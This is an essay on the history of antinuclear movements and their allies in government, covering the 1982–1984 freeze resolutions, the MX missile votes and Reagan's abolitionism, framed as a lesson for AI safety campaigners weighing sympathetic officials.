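# Sympathetic Leaders in Government: the Antinuclear Record and AI Safety

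## Antinuclear movements and the question of allies in high office

Antinuclear movements are organised citizen campaigns against the testing, building or deployment of nuclear weapons. Since 1945 they have worked mostly from outside government, through marches, petitions, lobbying and elections, to change a policy that very few people inside government control. Some of their gains came when one of those people shared part of their aims. Presidents John F. Kennedy and Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev all signed agreements that protesters had wanted in some form, and a few members of Congress wrote protesters' demands into bills. How much of this the movements caused is still in dispute. AI safety campaigners now have to decide how far to rely on potential allies of their own, the legislators, officials and heads of AI companies who called for limits on advanced AI in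 2025 and 2026.

### Two waves of protest

The sociologist David Meyer points out in *How to Save the World* that some people are always campaigning against nuclear weapons, but they reach a large public only occasionally. Two peaks in their reach matter most here.

One wave of protest grew out of nuclear tests in the open air. In 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific with the force of about 1,000 Hiroshima bombs, and radioactive fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*, some 9,000 scientists in 43 countries signed the chemist Linus Pauling's petition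 for a test ban in 1957, and a new American group, the Committee for a SANE Nuclear Policy (SANE), began placing newspaper advertisements about the dangers of nuclear war that year. The timeline also records that about 100,000 American women left their homes and offices in a "strike" for a ban in November 1961. The British marches to and from Aldermaston, a weapons research site, drew as many as 150,000 people, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*. The wave subsided after the three governments signed a partial test ban in August 1963.

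The other peak, in the early 1980s, was a response to a new weapons buildup. By December 1981, 76 percent of Americans in one survey thought nuclear war likely within a few years. Randall Forsberg, a disarmament researcher, had proposed in 1979 that peace groups unite behind a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, reports more than 2.3 million signatures on freeze petitions and average support of 72 percent in five polls from 1983. He puts the New York rally of 12 June 1982 at nearly a million people, while the Arms Control Association says about 750,000. In Western Europe, crowds marched against the American missiles that NATO planned to station there. The Reagan administration opposed the freeze throughout, and Congress never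 made it law. The movement had largely dropped out of sight by the late 1980s, when the large disarmament agreements began.

The main steps from 1963 to 1996, drawn from the chronologies of the Arms Control Association, were these:

| Year | Step | Terms | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | No tests in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water | Testing continued underground |
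| 1968 | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Limits on the spread of nuclear weapons; a pledge to seek an end to all tests | The parties extended it indefinitely in 1995 |
| 1972 | ABM Treaty and SALT I | Caps on missile defences and on launchers for long-range missiles | SALT I expired in 1977; the US left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| 1979 | SALT II | 2,250 long-range missile launchers and bombers each | Never entered into force |
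| 1987 | INF Treaty | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles; the US withdrew in 2019 |
| 1991 | START I | 6,000 deployed long-range warheads each | Expired in 2009 |
| 1991 | Presidential initiatives | Parallel pledges by Presidents Bush and Gorbachev to withdraw most short-range weapons | Cuts of about 5,000 American and 13,000 Russian warheads, without a treaty |
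| 1992 | US testing moratorium | A nine-month halt, by act of Congress | President Clinton extended it in 1993 |
| 1993 | START II | 3,000 to 3,500 deployed long-range warheads each | Never took effect |
| 1996 | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | No nuclear test explosions anywhere | The US Senate rejected it in 1999; not in force |

A signature on this list is weaker evidence of success than it looks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, Cold War agreements rarely forced either side to change its planned forces much, and Meyer notes that the number of nuclear tests rose after 1963. The gains also did not last. New START, the 2010 successor to these treaties, expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang 2026) reports that no legally binding limit on American or Russian long-range weapons remains.

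### Four terms

An *elite ally* is a person with formal power, such as a president, minister, legislator, senior official or head of a company, who supports at least some of a movement's demands. For example, Senator Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, co-sponsored the 1982 nuclear freeze resolution and the 1992 amendment that halted American nuclear tests. Partial agreement is enough to count as an ally, because people in office seldom want everything a movement wants.

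*Political opportunity* means conditions in government that make a movement more likely to get results. Sociologists disagree about how much the term covers. *Protest and Political Opportunities* (Meyer 2004) takes a common list from Doug McAdam: wider public access to the political system, divisions within the elite, elite allies, and less repression. Almeida (2019) gives a similar list and adds shifts in electoral alignments. An example is the spring of 1993, when a plan to resume nuclear testing divided the Clinton administration, and 38 senators and 159 representatives signed letters in favour of extending the moratorium.

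*Co-optation* means taking over a movement's language, or a weakened form of its demand, so that pressure for the full demand falls. Supporters of the freeze could suspect it in April 1982, when Reagan told those protesting against nuclear war "I'm with you" while his officials were planning a campaign against the freeze. In a scheme that Giugni (1998) reviews in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, the sociologist William Gamson used the word more narrowly, for a group that gains recognition from the authorities but no new advantages.

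*Demobilisation* is the loss of members, money and attention that follows when a movement's supporters think the matter is won, lost or in safe hands. After 1963, many activists concluded from the test ban and better relations between Washington and Moscow that the nuclear crisis was over. Peace Magazine mentions exhaustion and the pull of the campaign against the Vietnam War as other reasons for the movement's decline. The treaty also moved tests underground, so fallout, the grievance people had felt most directly, was no longer a major public worry. Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* connects this to the drop in popular pressure. In Meyer's account, a movement can demobilise once institutions appear able to manage a problem, even if they have not solved it.

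The theory usually counts elite allies as an opportunity for a movement, but Meyer found that American antinuclear activists reached their widest audiences when policy looked most hostile and the ordinary routes to influence looked closed. Visible activism was least likely when a president openly embraced the activists' aims. An ally in office can improve a movement's chance of getting something while weakening its ability to keep pressing its demands.

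### What different allies control

A head of government can order a halt to tests, open negotiations and sign a treaty. Gorbachev suspended Soviet testing in 1985 without waiting for the Americans. An American president has less freedom, because a treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate and his own departments may resist. Burr and Montford write that Dwight Eisenhower personally wanted to stop testing, but for years he was reluctant to oppose the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American bomb programme.

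A legislator who sponsors a bill has a vote, some control over spending and the ability to put a subject on the agenda. Meyer thinks members of Congress generally have only indirect influence on nuclear weapons policy. This is probably right, but 1992 was a large exception. That year the Senate voted 55 to 40, and the House 224 to 151, for a moratorium on nuclear testing that the administration opposed, and President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed the law that contained it.

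Advisers cannot give orders or cast votes, but they have access to officials who can, and some control over the facts those officials see. In 1958, Eisenhower's science advisers argued that limits on nuclear testing had merit and studied how inspectors might verify them. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, was on the other side and used the same kind of access to play down fallout.

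Another possible ally is the director of a weapons laboratory, the nearest nuclear counterpart to the head of an AI company. A director can say with authority whether the country could do without a test or a weapon, and opponents of a ban find that testimony hard to dismiss. For most of the period, such testimony went against the movement. Laboratory scientists resisted a test ban in the 1950s, and Edward Teller, a former director of the Livermore laboratory, attacked the 1963 treaty. In 1998 President Clinton secured the laboratory directors' support for the comprehensive test ban, but the Senate rejected it the next year. The record on laboratory directors is thin, and the comparison is imperfect because a director does the government's work and could not have ended the arms race by refusing to do that work.

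### The causal problem

Wittner's *Toward Nuclear Abolition* gives one of two competing accounts of the 1980s. It argues that the freeze campaign and similar movements abroad foiled the plans of hawkish officials and forced them into arms control and disarmament. On this account, Reagan's antinuclear stand owed much to his administration realizing that the movement had become a political force, and Gorbachev, who had adopted the movement's ideas, then made it hard for Washington to refuse.

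The opposing view is that leaders' own convictions decided the outcome. The Wilson Center's *Book Launch--Toward Nuclear Abolition* summarises an event at which James Goodby, an American ambassador, replied to Wittner. Goodby called Reagan the most antinuclear president since the bomb appeared and said that Reagan had opposed earlier arms agreements because they did not go far enough.

Each side grants the other something. Goodby accepted that public pressure had an effect on policy in the 1980s, and Wittner said that activism achieved most when it joined with sympathetic people in power. What remains between them is a question about cause, and it can be put fairly exactly. Suppose that a protest wave demands something and a leader afterwards does it, or does part of it. Four explanations fit that sequence:

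- The movement persuaded him. Its arguments changed what he believed.
- The movement pressed him. His beliefs stayed as they were, but refusal had become too costly in votes, in congressional support for his weapons programmes or in standing abroad.
- He was already convinced, and the movement gave him political cover. It lowered the price of something he wanted to do.
- Something else moved him, such as a crisis, an offer from the other side or a strategic interest, and he would have acted without any protest.

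Two thought experiments help separate these explanations. Without the movement, the leader would still have acted only if the last explanation is true. If the movement had faced a leader with opposite convictions, enough pressure would still have made that leader give way, but a leader offered only political cover would not have used it. Persuasion would have depended on whether the new leader was willing to listen. If pressure explains the decision, campaigners need to build numbers, and it matters less who holds office. If the explanation is cover, a movement may have to wait a long time for the right person to take office.

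Real cases mix these motives. The declassified papers that Burr and Montford collected on the 1963 treaty show concern about world opinion, but also about the spread of nuclear weapons, and China's bomb in particular. Causes are hard to prove even when a case looks simple. In 1995 the oil company Shell dropped its plan to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation, in the North Sea after Greenpeace called a boycott and sales fell. Giugni observes that one still cannot rule out that a member of the political elite intervened and caused the reversal.

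Allies in government can also influence the movement. Meyer finds that antinuclear movements generally grow when experts and officials disagree among themselves and the losing side turns to the public. In those cases, the sympathetic insiders came before the protest and helped cause it. It is also possible for one event to affect both the public and officials. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened the public and made the American and Soviet governments keener on a test ban.

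### Evidence that could tell the explanations apart

Timing is the easiest evidence to get about whether a movement influenced a leader. A conviction on record before the protest wave is evidence that the movement did not persuade the leader, while a change soon after a movement's success suggests some influence. Reagan began saying in public that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" in April 1982, a month after senators announced the freeze resolution. The movement very likely affected what he said, but the timing doesn't show whether he was yielding to it or taking the opportunity to say what he already thought.

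Private records are more helpful because leaders have less reason to perform in closed meetings. In May 1954 Eisenhower complained to his National Security Council that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and he wanted to consider a moratorium for that reason. This is good evidence of pressure, though from opinion abroad as much as from protesters at home. Reagan's remark to his secretary of state, George Shultz, in the autumn of 1983 is harder to interpret. He said that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose abolishing all nuclear weapons. Wittner takes this as a sign that protest had rattled Reagan. The phrase "an issue" does suggest political pressure, but the proposal went far beyond a freeze, and Reagan could have offered much less if he only wanted to quiet the protesters.

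Memoirs and later interviews are poorer evidence. Meyer warns that leaders prefer to take the credit and are especially unwilling to share it with protesters on matters of national security. He prefers to look for policy changes that are hard to explain without the protest. Because insiders tend not to credit protesters, one who does deserves some extra weight. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, is one such insider, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*. The group Women Strike for Peace grew out of the 1961 strike.

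The fears of opponents inside government are useful evidence for a similar reason, especially when those opponents acted on them. Wittner quotes David Gergen, Reagan's communications director, who recalled that many of his colleagues saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of their plans for defence. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, chaired a group from the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department and other agencies whose members were to travel the country speaking against it. Officials would not have gone to that trouble over a movement they thought harmless. But they feared that Congress would stop paying for new weapons and that Reagan might suffer at the 1984 election. Their fear therefore supports the claim that the movement put pressure on the administration, but has little bearing on whether it changed the president's mind.

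That leaves comparison with leaders who met the same pressure and did not act, or who acted without it. There are few such leaders, and they differ in so many ways that comparing any two shows little. Eisenhower and Kennedy both faced the protest against testing and had some sympathy with its aim. Eisenhower got as far as a moratorium in 1958 and had a treaty within reach in May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane and the summit collapsed. Pressure and sympathy together were not enough. The French president Jacques Chirac had little sympathy to begin with. He resumed testing in September 1995 despite a worldwide consumer boycott and ended the series the following January. But between announcing the tests and the first explosion, he came out in favour of a complete ban, which suggests that pressure can move an unwilling leader part of the way. Jimmy Carter was willing,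 but he held office between the two waves of protest. He sought a comprehensive test ban from 1977 to 1980 against opposition from the Pentagon, the Energy Department and Congress, and left office without one, although the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan might have prevented the treaty anyway.

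## The freeze resolutions in Congress, 1982 to 1984

The freeze campaign did not have the president's support. Its first powerful allies were members of Congress, who came forward at least a year before the organisers had planned to approach them. Participants later disagreed about whether this help had advanced the movement or exhausted it. The texts of the resolutions and the votes on them settle part of that disagreement.

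### From Forsberg's "Call" to a joint resolution

Randall Forsberg called for a freeze in a 1980 memorandum, the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". According to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, her plan covered warheads, the fissile material for them, and the missiles and aircraft meant to deliver them. The United States and the Soviet Union could maintain their existing weapons, and reductions would come later. She thought the halt was urgent because the next generation of missiles would be able to attack the other side's nuclear forces, which would make war more likely in a crisis.

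Senator Mark Hatfield had taken up the same idea a year earlier, proposing a mutual halt as an amendment to SALT II. Randy Kehler, a community organiser who became the freeze campaign's national coordinator, described the amendment's origin in an interview for WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level*. As he understood it, Hatfield got the amendment largely from advisers, some of them members of the Sojourners religious community in Washington, who had been talking with Forsberg and other activists for a couple of years. Kehler heard about the amendment in western Massachusetts, before he and his colleagues there had heard the idea from Forsberg. He thought he could explain it to a neighbour, but not SALT II. In November 1980 he and his colleagues got a mutual halt onto the ballot in about 62 towns and cities. It won by two to one in Kehler's memory, and by three to two according to the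 historian Bradford Martin in Macmillan's *Calling to Halt*. Reagan carried most of the same towns that day.

In early 1982 politicians approached the freeze campaign, as Douglas Waller, then an aide to Representative Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, described in WGBH's *Congress under the New Reagan Administration*. Markey was drafting a bill against the spread of nuclear weapons and had concluded that the United States could not persuade other countries to go without them while it was building more. That February he sent another aide, Peter Franchot, to the campaign's conference in Denver to find out whether the movement had political potential, and Franchot came back excited. Senator Edward Kennedy had expected to hear about the economy on visits home to Massachusetts, because the country was in a recession, but found that people wanted to ask him about the freeze. Hatfield was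 getting the same questions in Oregon. Kennedy was also preparing to run for president in 1984, and Waller says he meant to make the freeze the country's leading foreign policy issue. Silvio Conte, the Republican who joined Markey in the House, represented most of the area where the first referendum had won.

Kehler and Forsberg spoke to Kennedy by phone the night after the Denver conference. They were thrilled but also worried, because they had meant to stay out of Washington until they had solid support around the country. Pressure on policymakers was only the third of four stages in the strategy the campaign had adopted in 1981. But as Kehler put it, "who was going to say no to Senators Kennedy and Hatfield"? On 10 March 1982 the two senators, with Markey and Conte in the House, introduced identical resolutions and presented them to a packed press conference at American University.

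### The same word in two resolutions

The short Kennedy-Hatfield resolution made a mutual and verifiable freeze "an immediate strategic arms control objective", but left the two governments to "decide when and how" to achieve one. This was already softer than Forsberg's "Call", because the governments could choose a distant date. The resolution still clearly put the freeze first and cuts to both forces second, for example by an agreed percentage each year. This order rested on the view that the two arsenals were roughly equal, so both sides could stop at once without either losing by it.

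Senators Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, and John Warner, a Virginia Republican, offered a rival resolution that also used the word "freeze". It called for the United States to propose a long-term freeze "at equal and sharply reduced levels of forces". The Federation of American Scientists' *Reagan Administration Confronts the Freeze and a Rising Popular Consciousness* (1982) compared the two texts clause by clause. The Jackson-Warner preamble described the existing balance as unequal and dangerous, so a senator who signed it accepted that the Soviet Union was ahead. The resolution also didn't specify which weapons or activities the two sides would freeze.

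The order of steps mattered because it affected the weapons the Reagan administration wanted to build. In *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress, Lowenthal and Freedman (1982) found that an immediate freeze would suspend at least three of the five parts of Reagan's strategic forces programme: the new bombers, the new submarines and the MX missile basing plan. If reductions had to come first, the United States could continue with all of them while it negotiated, and the Soviet Union could keep building too. Reagan endorsed Jackson-Warner on 31 March. Lowenthal and Freedman observed that from then on politicians argued less about whether to have a freeze than about whether it should come before or after reductions.

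This was plainly co-optation, and the Federation of American Scientists used the word at the time. Elsewhere in the same issue, it predicted that the administration could not co-opt the freeze because the administration had already complained too loudly about the freeze's effect on Europe. Movement activists called the Jackson-Warner version the "phony freeze", but it appealed to a real doubt among voters. Martin cites a New York Times/CBS poll in which 72 percent supported a freeze, but the figures roughly reversed when the question assumed that the freeze would preserve a Soviet lead.

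Some of the doubters in Congress were long-standing supporters of arms control. They argued that a complete freeze would take years to negotiate and would distract from SALT II, which had been signed but not ratified. Others shared those doubts but backed the freeze anyway to push Reagan to return to negotiations, so the sponsors included people who did not expect, or even want, a freeze.

### The votes on the freeze

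The first votes were in committee. On 9 June 1982 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted 12 to 5 for a resolution that praised Reagan's plan for Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) and did not mention a freeze. Two weeks later the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 28 to 8 for a resolution that made a freeze the first aim of those talks and added approval of SALT II.

The full House took up this second text on 5 August. William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, moved to replace it with language close to Jackson-Warner, and the House agreed by 204 votes to 202 (Voteview, *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590*). Kehler and Waller both remembered losing by one vote, which is fair because one member switching sides would have produced a tie, and an amendment fails on a tie. Kehler also remembered that the "pure freeze" was on the floor that day, which is less accurate because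 the text had an added clause on SALT II.

The House then passed the resolution as Broomfield had rewritten it, 273 to 125. Only 204 members had voted for his substitute, and at most 29 had missed that vote, so at least 40 members must have voted to keep the immediate freeze and then, the same day, voted for the version that replaced it. They may have preferred any statement on arms control to none, but fewer than 202 members firmly supported an immediate freeze.

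In November, freeze measures won on 25 of the 28 state and local ballots where they appeared. Supporters claimed a gain of 20 to 30 votes in the new House, and Martin puts it at 26. The election took place during a recession, and The Christian Science Monitor's *On the MX, Congress follows public* gives the net Democratic gain as 26 seats, the same number. Waller thought only a few of the new members owed their seats to the freeze.

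Debate in the new House began in March 1983 and lasted into May. At first the sponsors held their ground. NZPA-Reuter's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea* reported that members had rejected attempts to exempt Reagan's build-up from the freeze and to make the freeze optional. Opponents then turned to delay and to a long run of amendments. The House finally passed the resolution on 4 May, by 278 votes to 149. In the final text, a freeze still came before reductions, but the additions summarised by Voteview took much of the force out of it:

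- Until the two countries ratified an agreement, nothing in the resolution would prevent the United States from modernising and deploying its weapons.
- NATO could go ahead with the missiles it planned for Europe if there was no agreement with the Soviet Union.
- Each side could replace old weapons one for one with weapons of the same type.
- The United States would keep up a programme of nuclear research and development.

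Another amendment, by Representative Elliott Levitas, would end any freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time. Reagan called the amendment "especially welcome" in a statement the next day (Reagan Library, 1983). House Republican leader Robert Michel told members that the "pure 'freeze' has lost", according to Illinois Periodicals Online. Kehler thought the freeze had survived basically intact.

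Kehler's argument has some merit, because Kennedy-Hatfield had never required the United States to stop before the Soviet Union did. The modernisation clause mostly stated what the original resolution implied. But the original had also put pressure on the administration by making new weapons look like an obstacle to an agreement. After the amendments, a member could vote for the freeze and tell constituents that it left every weapon in the budget untouched.

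The freeze had less chance in the Senate, which had a Republican majority. In September 1983 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee could not muster a majority for either the freeze or a newer proposal called the build-down, under which each side would retire two old warheads for every new one it deployed. Kennedy then offered the freeze as an amendment to a bill on the federal debt limit. The sponsors did not expect to win, but they wanted every senator on record before the election year. On 31 October the Senate voted 58 to 40 to table the amendment, which killed it. By then the administration had put a version of the build-down into its START position, so senators who had voted against the freeze had another arms control proposal to support.

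### Votes on weapons

A freeze would have stopped the MX, a large new land-based missile with several warheads. The votes on MX funding decided whether the government could spend money on the missile, so they are the best available check on what the freeze votes meant.

Critics of the missile had an early success in December 1982, when the House refused money to begin producing it, with 50 Republicans joining the majority. The freeze movement probably made it safer to vote against the missile, but the problem of how to base it would have caused trouble without the movement. Congress held back money for five missiles only until the administration found a convincing way to base them, and a Senate subcommittee on nuclear forces had voted 9 to 0 in March 1982 to withhold funds for much the same reason. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) therefore overstates the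 movement's role in crediting it with the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history.

The administration came back with a new basing plan in the spring of 1983. The roll calls for that year, including those on the freeze, were these:

| Date | Chamber | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | House | Pass the amended freeze resolution | Passed, 278–149 | Voteview |
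| 24 May | House | Release money for the MX | Passed, 239–186 | Voteview |
| 25 May | Senate | Release money for the MX | Passed, 59–39 | Voteview |
| 20 July | House | Remove MX procurement from the defence bill | Failed, 207–220 | Voteview |
| 21 July | House | Bar flight tests of anti-satellite weapons until Congress authorises them | Failed, 142–275 | Voteview |
| 26 July | Senate | Bar money for deploying the MX | Failed, 42–57 | Voteview |
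| 31 October | Senate | Table Kennedy's freeze amendment | Tabled, 58–40 | Voteview |
| 1 November | House | Cut $2.2 billion for MX procurement | Failed, 208–217 | Voteview |
| 7 November | Senate | Urge a mutual halt to flight tests of new multiple-warhead missiles | Failed, 42–50 | Voteview |

On 24 May, twenty days after passing the freeze, the House released the money for the MX missile. That day 186 members voted against the MX and about 10 did not vote. Even if all of them had supported the freeze, at least 82 of its 278 supporters, close to three in ten, must have voted for the missile. The real number was almost certainly higher. Activists were furious and called the members who voted for both "Freeze Phonies".

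Waller partly defended the members who voted for both the freeze and American weapons. He called the pair of votes a classic flip-flop, but noted that the freeze was bilateral, so a member could sincerely want both sides to stop and still vote for American weapons while the Soviet Union was building its own. Many voters also wanted both a strong defence and arms control. Kehler was harsher, guessing that fewer than 100 of the members who voted for the freeze, and perhaps only 50, thought it was a good idea. He believed the rest had voted for it under pressure from their constituents, in a vote that had no consequences for them.

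House votes that would have delayed a particular weapon drew between 142 and 208 supporters. Roll calls can't measure belief, and members had reasons to oppose the MX that were unrelated to the freeze, such as its cost. Still, the totals suggest that Kehler's guess was low, and they support his larger criticism that the campaign was wrong to tell people that two thirds of the House was on its side.

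Congress limited the MX but did not cancel it. Representative Les AuCoin, an Oregon Democrat, had warned in May 1983 that no strategic weapon had been permanently cancelled after reaching that stage of funding, according to Southern Changes' *Southerners in Congress Save the MX* (1984). The House approved 21 more missiles in March 1985, by 217 votes to 210. Later that year it voted 233 to 184 for a limit of 40, and Congress eventually capped deployment at 50, half of what the administration had wanted. Local freeze sentiment helped the missile's opponents in a few places. The Christian Science Monitor's *MX vote foils Reagan and O'Neill* suggested it might have played a part in turning one California Republican, Ed Zschau, against the missile in 1984. In the same vote, supporters of the MX won over several members from North Carolina who had opposed it the previous November.

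### What the sponsors added

Kennedy's main contribution was to draw attention to the freeze. Waller argues that the White House could have ignored a freeze resolution from almost any other member, but not one from a likely opponent in the next presidential election. Secretary of State Alexander Haig attacked Kennedy's resolution the day after its introduction, and Reagan soon followed, which gave reporters a conflict to write about. Kennedy also had a large staff and a network of experts gathered for his campaign. Within two weeks he had held a public forum with Hiroshima survivors, bishops and former officials, and in about the same time he and Hatfield produced a book on the freeze.

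Kehler agreed that the publicity spread the word faster than the campaign could. The campaign's first-year budget had been around $40,000, and now strangers were telephoning to ask where to send a cheque. New local groups formed so quickly that the national office could not keep a complete list. Some of this would have happened anyway. Just before the press conference, 159 of Vermont's 180 towns had backed a freeze at their annual meetings, which had already drawn national press coverage. By late March, Kehler reported activity in 279 of the 435 congressional districts, too many for the press conference to have produced in twelve days.

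The sponsors also made the freeze look respectable. Four of the first 19 Senate sponsors were Republicans, and the endorsers included William Colby, a former director of the CIA, and Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory. This helped when Reagan was suggesting that foreign agents were involved in the movement. But the freeze did not last as a cross-party effort. Kehler recalled that polls found little difference between Republican and Democratic voters on the freeze, while in Congress the Democrats embraced it and most Republicans kept away. Kennedy's prominence probably contributed to that, because the presidential ambition that made the White House respond also gave Republicans a reason to treat the resolution as his.

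Ambition does not fully explain Kennedy's interest in the freeze. He announced in December 1982 that he would not run for president, and he still forced the Senate to vote on the freeze ten months later. Hatfield's commitment began before the movement was well known and outlasted it, continuing to the 1992 law that halted nuclear tests. AuCoin, another early sponsor, later helped pass a ban on testing anti-satellite weapons. These later limits are the best evidence that the sponsors' involvement had a lasting effect, but they came years after the 1983 votes, and other causes could have contributed.

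### Did Congress co-opt the freeze?

The resolution was not binding. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* described a veto as almost certain even if the Senate passed it, and without a veto the president could still have declined to negotiate. The Senate had made a similar request in April 1970, when it voted 73 to 6 to ask President Nixon to propose an immediate halt to the deployment of strategic weapons, but the arms race continued. People have sometimes remembered the 1983 resolution as stronger than it was. AuCoin wrote in his memoir, quoted in Washington County Heritage's *Nuclear Freeze*, that it "banned ballistic-missile flight tests". The resolution itself banned no tests, though a negotiated freeze would have banned them.

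In December 1983 the campaign tried to correct this. Its national conference decided to press Congress to cut off money for testing warheads and for testing and deploying new ballistic missiles and anti-satellite weapons, as long as the Soviet Union stopped the same activities. According to the National Academies, this split the freeze's supporters in Congress, because members could no longer back the campaign's proposal and also vote for the MX. The number of supporters fell. Part of the May 1983 majority had therefore depended on the resolution having no consequences. A binding demand in 1982 would have attracted far fewer sponsors and far less publicity, but the campaign would have known sooner how many allies it had.

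The effect of the faster timetable is harder to judge. Waller said that organisers had planned to build local support for several years before going to Congress in 1983 or 1984, and that Kennedy's sponsorship "telescoped" the process. Some activists stayed bitter about the change. Waller thought it was good for them, because a president controls foreign policy and the most Congress could do was push him towards negotiating. Kehler regretted the haste but doubted that the campaign could have done much differently.

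The votes mostly support Waller here. Republicans held the Senate until 1987, so a better organised campaign arriving in 1984 would have met the same president and a similar Senate. Waiting might have brought more disciplined lobbying and a cleaner text in the House, but it would have been very unlikely to produce a law. The harm from starting early was that supporters came to expect too much. Kehler recalled that the burst of press coverage in early 1982, the June rally in New York, the autumn referendums and the House victory of May 1983 each persuaded newcomers that they were about to win, and he admitted that even some experienced organisers were fooled.

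Kehler's own charge of co-optation was aimed largely at the movement. He thought activists went wrong when they confused a citizens' campaign with a congressional lobby and started to break the freeze into "bite-sized pieces" that members might accept. A lobby has to work with the votes it can find, he argued, but if the movement also lowers its demands, nobody is left to define the larger one. The Senate votes of 1983 support his argument to some extent. The full freeze had 40 votes against tabling. A bar on deploying the MX and a mutual halt to certain missile tests, the latter offered by Republican Nancy Kassebaum of Kansas, each got 42, only two more than the full freeze. The smaller demand did better in the House, where opponents of the MX came within five switched votes of cutting its money in November.

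Martin argues instead, in the Macmillan chapter, that the freeze was easy to co-opt because it had no militant wing. Its leaders had wanted a respectable, middle-class movement, and politicians faced no more radical group that would make a concession to the moderates look attractive. This is plausible, but it cannot be tested against the record of 1982 to 1984. Direct action might as easily have frightened off the Republicans and cautious Democrats who made up the majority of May 1983.

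The last stage was the 1984 election. The Democratic Party had endorsed the freeze in 1982, and its 1984 platform promised that a Democratic president would begin temporary moratoria on the day he took office, for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. These would cover underground nuclear tests, anti-satellite weapons and new ballistic missiles, among other things, and would lead to a full freeze. The promise was more specific than anything Congress had passed. Kehler met the candidate, Walter Mondale, questioned him closely and came away satisfied. But in front of general audiences, he said, Mondale "minced words", and in the debates Mondale tried so hard to sound tough that Reagan came across as the peace candidate. The movement had tied its demand to one party's nominee, and when Mondale lost 49 states, it had no ally with a chance of carrying the demand out.

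Accounts differ on when the decline began. The National Academies found that the freeze had lost some prominence by the spring of 1984, when it had become one of several arms control proposals in Congress. Waller thought that middle-class enthusiasm faded once Reagan became more willing to negotiate, which fits David Meyer's finding that movements can shrink when institutions seem to be dealing with a problem. Kehler placed the decline after Reagan's re-election. Until then, he said, the campaign was still gaining money, local groups and lobbying networks, though the press had lost interest. Its conference in December 1984, a month after the election, was the largest it had held. Attendance may not reflect the strength of the wider movement, however, because people who go to a national conference are usually the last to leave. If Kehler is right, the House vote of May 1983 did not demobilise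 the movement.

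## Reagan's private wish to abolish nuclear weapons

Ronald Reagan hoped to eliminate nuclear weapons, a more ambitious goal than that of the freeze campaign, whose candidate he beat in 1984. At a summit in October 1986, he and Mikhail Gorbachev briefly agreed to do it. He had earlier asked Congress for the MX missile, fought the freeze in state after state and claimed in November 1982 that Soviet agents had started the movement. Historians disagree about whether his own beliefs, the protests against him or a scare in late 1983 did most to lead him to negotiate.

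### The evidence that Reagan was an abolitionist

Paul Lettow (2006), in *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, dates Reagan's abolitionism to 1945, when he was a film actor and a liberal Democrat. That December Reagan planned to read an antinuclear poem at a rally in Hollywood, but Warner Brothers stopped him, saying his contract did not allow it. Most of his politics later changed, but Lettow finds that his hatred of nuclear weapons did not. As governor of California, Reagan often told his aides that the weapons should be abolished. He visited the Livermore laboratory in 1967 and liked the idea of missile defence, but did not endorse the system that scientists described to him, because it relied on nuclear warheads. He also came to believe that the biblical story of Armageddon foretold a nuclear war, and that people could still prevent it.

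Martin and Annelise Anderson reached a similar view of Reagan in their 2009 book *Reagan's Secret War*, which draws on his letters, his diaries and National Security Council minutes. In 1979 Martin Anderson went with Reagan to the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado, where Reagan learned that the United States could not stop even one incoming missile.

Aides' accounts of Reagan's views as governor are weaker evidence than minutes and summit transcripts, because the aides were often speaking decades later, when abolitionism had become a flattering thing to remember about him. The minutes and transcripts show him returning to the subject in closed meetings where many of those present wished he would drop it. According to Lettow, Secretary of State George Shultz was the only senior figure in the administration who sympathised.

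Reagan saw no conflict between abolishing nuclear weapons and building more of them. He had set out much of his reasoning by 1963. He argued that the Soviet economy was too weak to keep up in an all-out arms race. Once Soviet leaders understood this, they would agree to deep cuts, which Reagan meant to continue down to zero, and they might also begin to change their political system. *George Shultz, Nuclear Statecraft and the Vision for a World Free of Nuclear Weapons* (2021) describes him as wanting both victory over the Soviet Union and abolition. In his plan, missile defence would make missiles less valuable and so easier to bargain away, and after abolition it would protect everyone against a cheat or a madman. Reagan compared it to keeping gas masks after a ban on chemical weapons.

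To a protester, the first stage of the plan looked just like the policy of a president who did not want to disarm at all. By November 1981 the administration included 32 members of the Committee on the Present Danger, which had led the opposition to Jimmy Carter's arms control efforts. The 32 included Reagan and Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense who told reporters that he did not believe in reaching agreements with the Russians and relying on them to comply. In October 1981 Reagan said that he could imagine the two sides using nuclear weapons on a European battlefield without a wider nuclear war.

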